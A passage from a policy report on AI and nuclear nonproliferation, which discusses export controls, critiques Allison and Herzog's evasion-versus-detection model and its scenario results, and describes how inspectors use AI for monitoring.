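Both positions have some merit. A company is more willing to sell a reactor if it trusts the buyer to keep the technology in peaceful use, and the suppliers say they have refused few requests from treaty members. But a count of refusals leaves out delays, and sales that nobody attempted because the paperwork looked too difficult. Countries outside the suppliers' group also have no vote on what it controls. Developing countries are not the only ones that find the system a burden. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Steering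 Committee for Nuclear Energy reviews NEA activities* (2026) describes an April 2026 briefing where officials and executives from companies such as Westinghouse, EDF and Hitachi discussed the system's administrative difficulties.

The objection is stronger for AI than for centrifuge parts, which have few other uses. A materials-design model can help find a better battery or catalyst, and a restriction on all foreign users, like the American order of June 2026, would take that tool away from a university in Jakarta as well as a weapons programme. Rules limited to particular customers or listed materials would be easier to defend. That matters because Resolution 1540 relies on these same countries to enforce controls at home.

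### A race between evasion and detection

In 2025, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of whether governments could rely more on finding secret weapons programmes if new rules come too slowly. The model covers only nuclear weapons programmes.

The model gives a score to the technology that helps a state run a secret programme and another to the technology that helps outsiders find it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

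index = evasion capability − detection capability

A positive index favours the secret programme. The scores start at 20 and 50, so the index starts at −30, with the detectors well ahead.

Allison and Herzog assume that evasion capability follows a smooth S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and other general-purpose tools for commercial reasons. They assume that detection capability rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

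In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, and ends the decade at 59. Allison and Herzog compare this with a "moonshot", a large, early investment that adds 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six, and brings detection to 82 by the end of the decade.

The next step converts the index into a chance of detection. With ordinary detectors, the formula is:

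chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

At the starting index of −30, detection is almost certain. It falls to 55% when the two sides are level and to about 12% when evasion is 10 points ahead, and it never goes below 10%. (One of the paper's printed versions of the formula has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as evasion improved.)

The model also depends on how often states start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years, based on about ten technically advanced countries each having a 0.5% chance of starting a programme in any year. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R), so an R of 0.40 gives a 33% chance.

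In some runs, the attempt rate rises to as much as four times its usual level once evasion is far ahead, since more governments might try if they expected to succeed. The results for the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years are:

| Growth in evasion capability | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, attempts can rise | Moonshot, attempts can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
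| Limited AI (doubles in 3 years) | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In this model, early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if AI develops slowly and roughly halves it at the middle speed. When growth is steep, making an improvement two years earlier helps more than making it twice as large. At the highest speed, the moonshot barely helps unless the attempt rate can rise, and even then the risk stays high. Allison and Herzog think governments would then gain more from export controls, restrictions on model weights and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

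### What the chosen numbers cannot show

Allison and Herzog call the index a "heuristic framework" and say it is not meant for prediction. Nobody has measured either capability, and the scale has no units. Allison and Herzog chose 20 and 50 to represent a common view among specialists that detection is comfortably ahead. The model can show how its assumptions fit together, but its 33% is not an estimate of the real risk.

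The result for the fastest growth depends heavily on two of these choices, the ceiling on evasion and the size of the steps in detection. Evasion can rise to 120, while even the moonshot raises detection only to 82, so detection eventually falls behind. Under the model's formulas, evasion overtakes ordinary detection after about 13 months and moonshot detection after about 17. Larger steps or a lower ceiling could reverse the result.

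The model also assumes that AI improves evasion continuously but detection only in occasional jumps. That may fairly describe government purchasing, but Allison and Herzog accept that AI could also greatly improve surveillance.

The model assumes 0.05 attempts a year, close to the historical rate of about 0.06. That rate is based on the four secret nuclear efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, leaving out the two that began earlier. It therefore excludes any programmes that nobody found. The model also treats attempts as independent, although one country's programme might well prompt its neighbour to start another. It leaves out alliances and regional rivalries, which probably affect decisions to start a programme more than technology does.

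One of the paper's claims about its own results looks wrong. It says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. By the formula above, the number would fall by only about 6%, because the chance of escaping detection falls from at most 90% to at most 85%. The effect reported in the paper's appendix is also much smaller. This matters because Allison and Herzog recommend raising this minimum, for example through wider environmental sampling, as one of the most effective policies.

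The model includes export controls only indirectly, as something that might slow the growth of evasion. The simulations show that slower growth would reduce the risk, but they do not estimate how much any particular rule would slow it. Allison and Herzog's case for controls in the fastest scenario is therefore reasonable, but their model does not test it.

### How inspectors and governments use AI

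Detection agencies have started using AI. Allison and Herzog report that the IAEA is applying it to remote monitoring and inspections. Software can search images and video for anything unusual, so that inspectors know where to look. The agency is also working with digital twins, computer models that show how a facility should behave if it is operating as declared. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining measurements of ground movement, sound and radioactive particles.

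Governments can also use commercial satellites, which photograph sites every day. Some can measure the heat from a reactor or enrichment plant, but software cannot yet identify such sites reliably by itself. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, financial and shipping records for purchases that might be part of a weapons programme.

New tools can take years to reach inspectors. Agencies have to validate the software, respect national sovereignty and protect companies' secrets, and much of their equipment is custom-built and underfunded. Allison and Herzog propose a joint initiative by governments, international inspectors and technology companies, with prizes for new tools and money for prototype sensors. They also suggest that groups of willing countries try new methods first.

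Inspectors also need permission to enter. The Additional Protocol applies only in countries that accept it, and both the European Union and the G7 are still urging the rest to join. Even if governments relied more on detection, they would still have to persuade one another to accept inspections.

Detection also depends partly on export controls, because analysts use control lists to decide which of millions of sales to examine. If governments let the lists become outdated, trade-analysis software would have less information for identifying suspicious sales, and a shipment of Sample 214 would look like any other shipment of industrial ceramic.

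Better detection can best make up for weaker controls on equipment for making nuclear material, because the plants are hard to hide. It can help much less with explosives or a new structural material, which may come from an ordinary factory.
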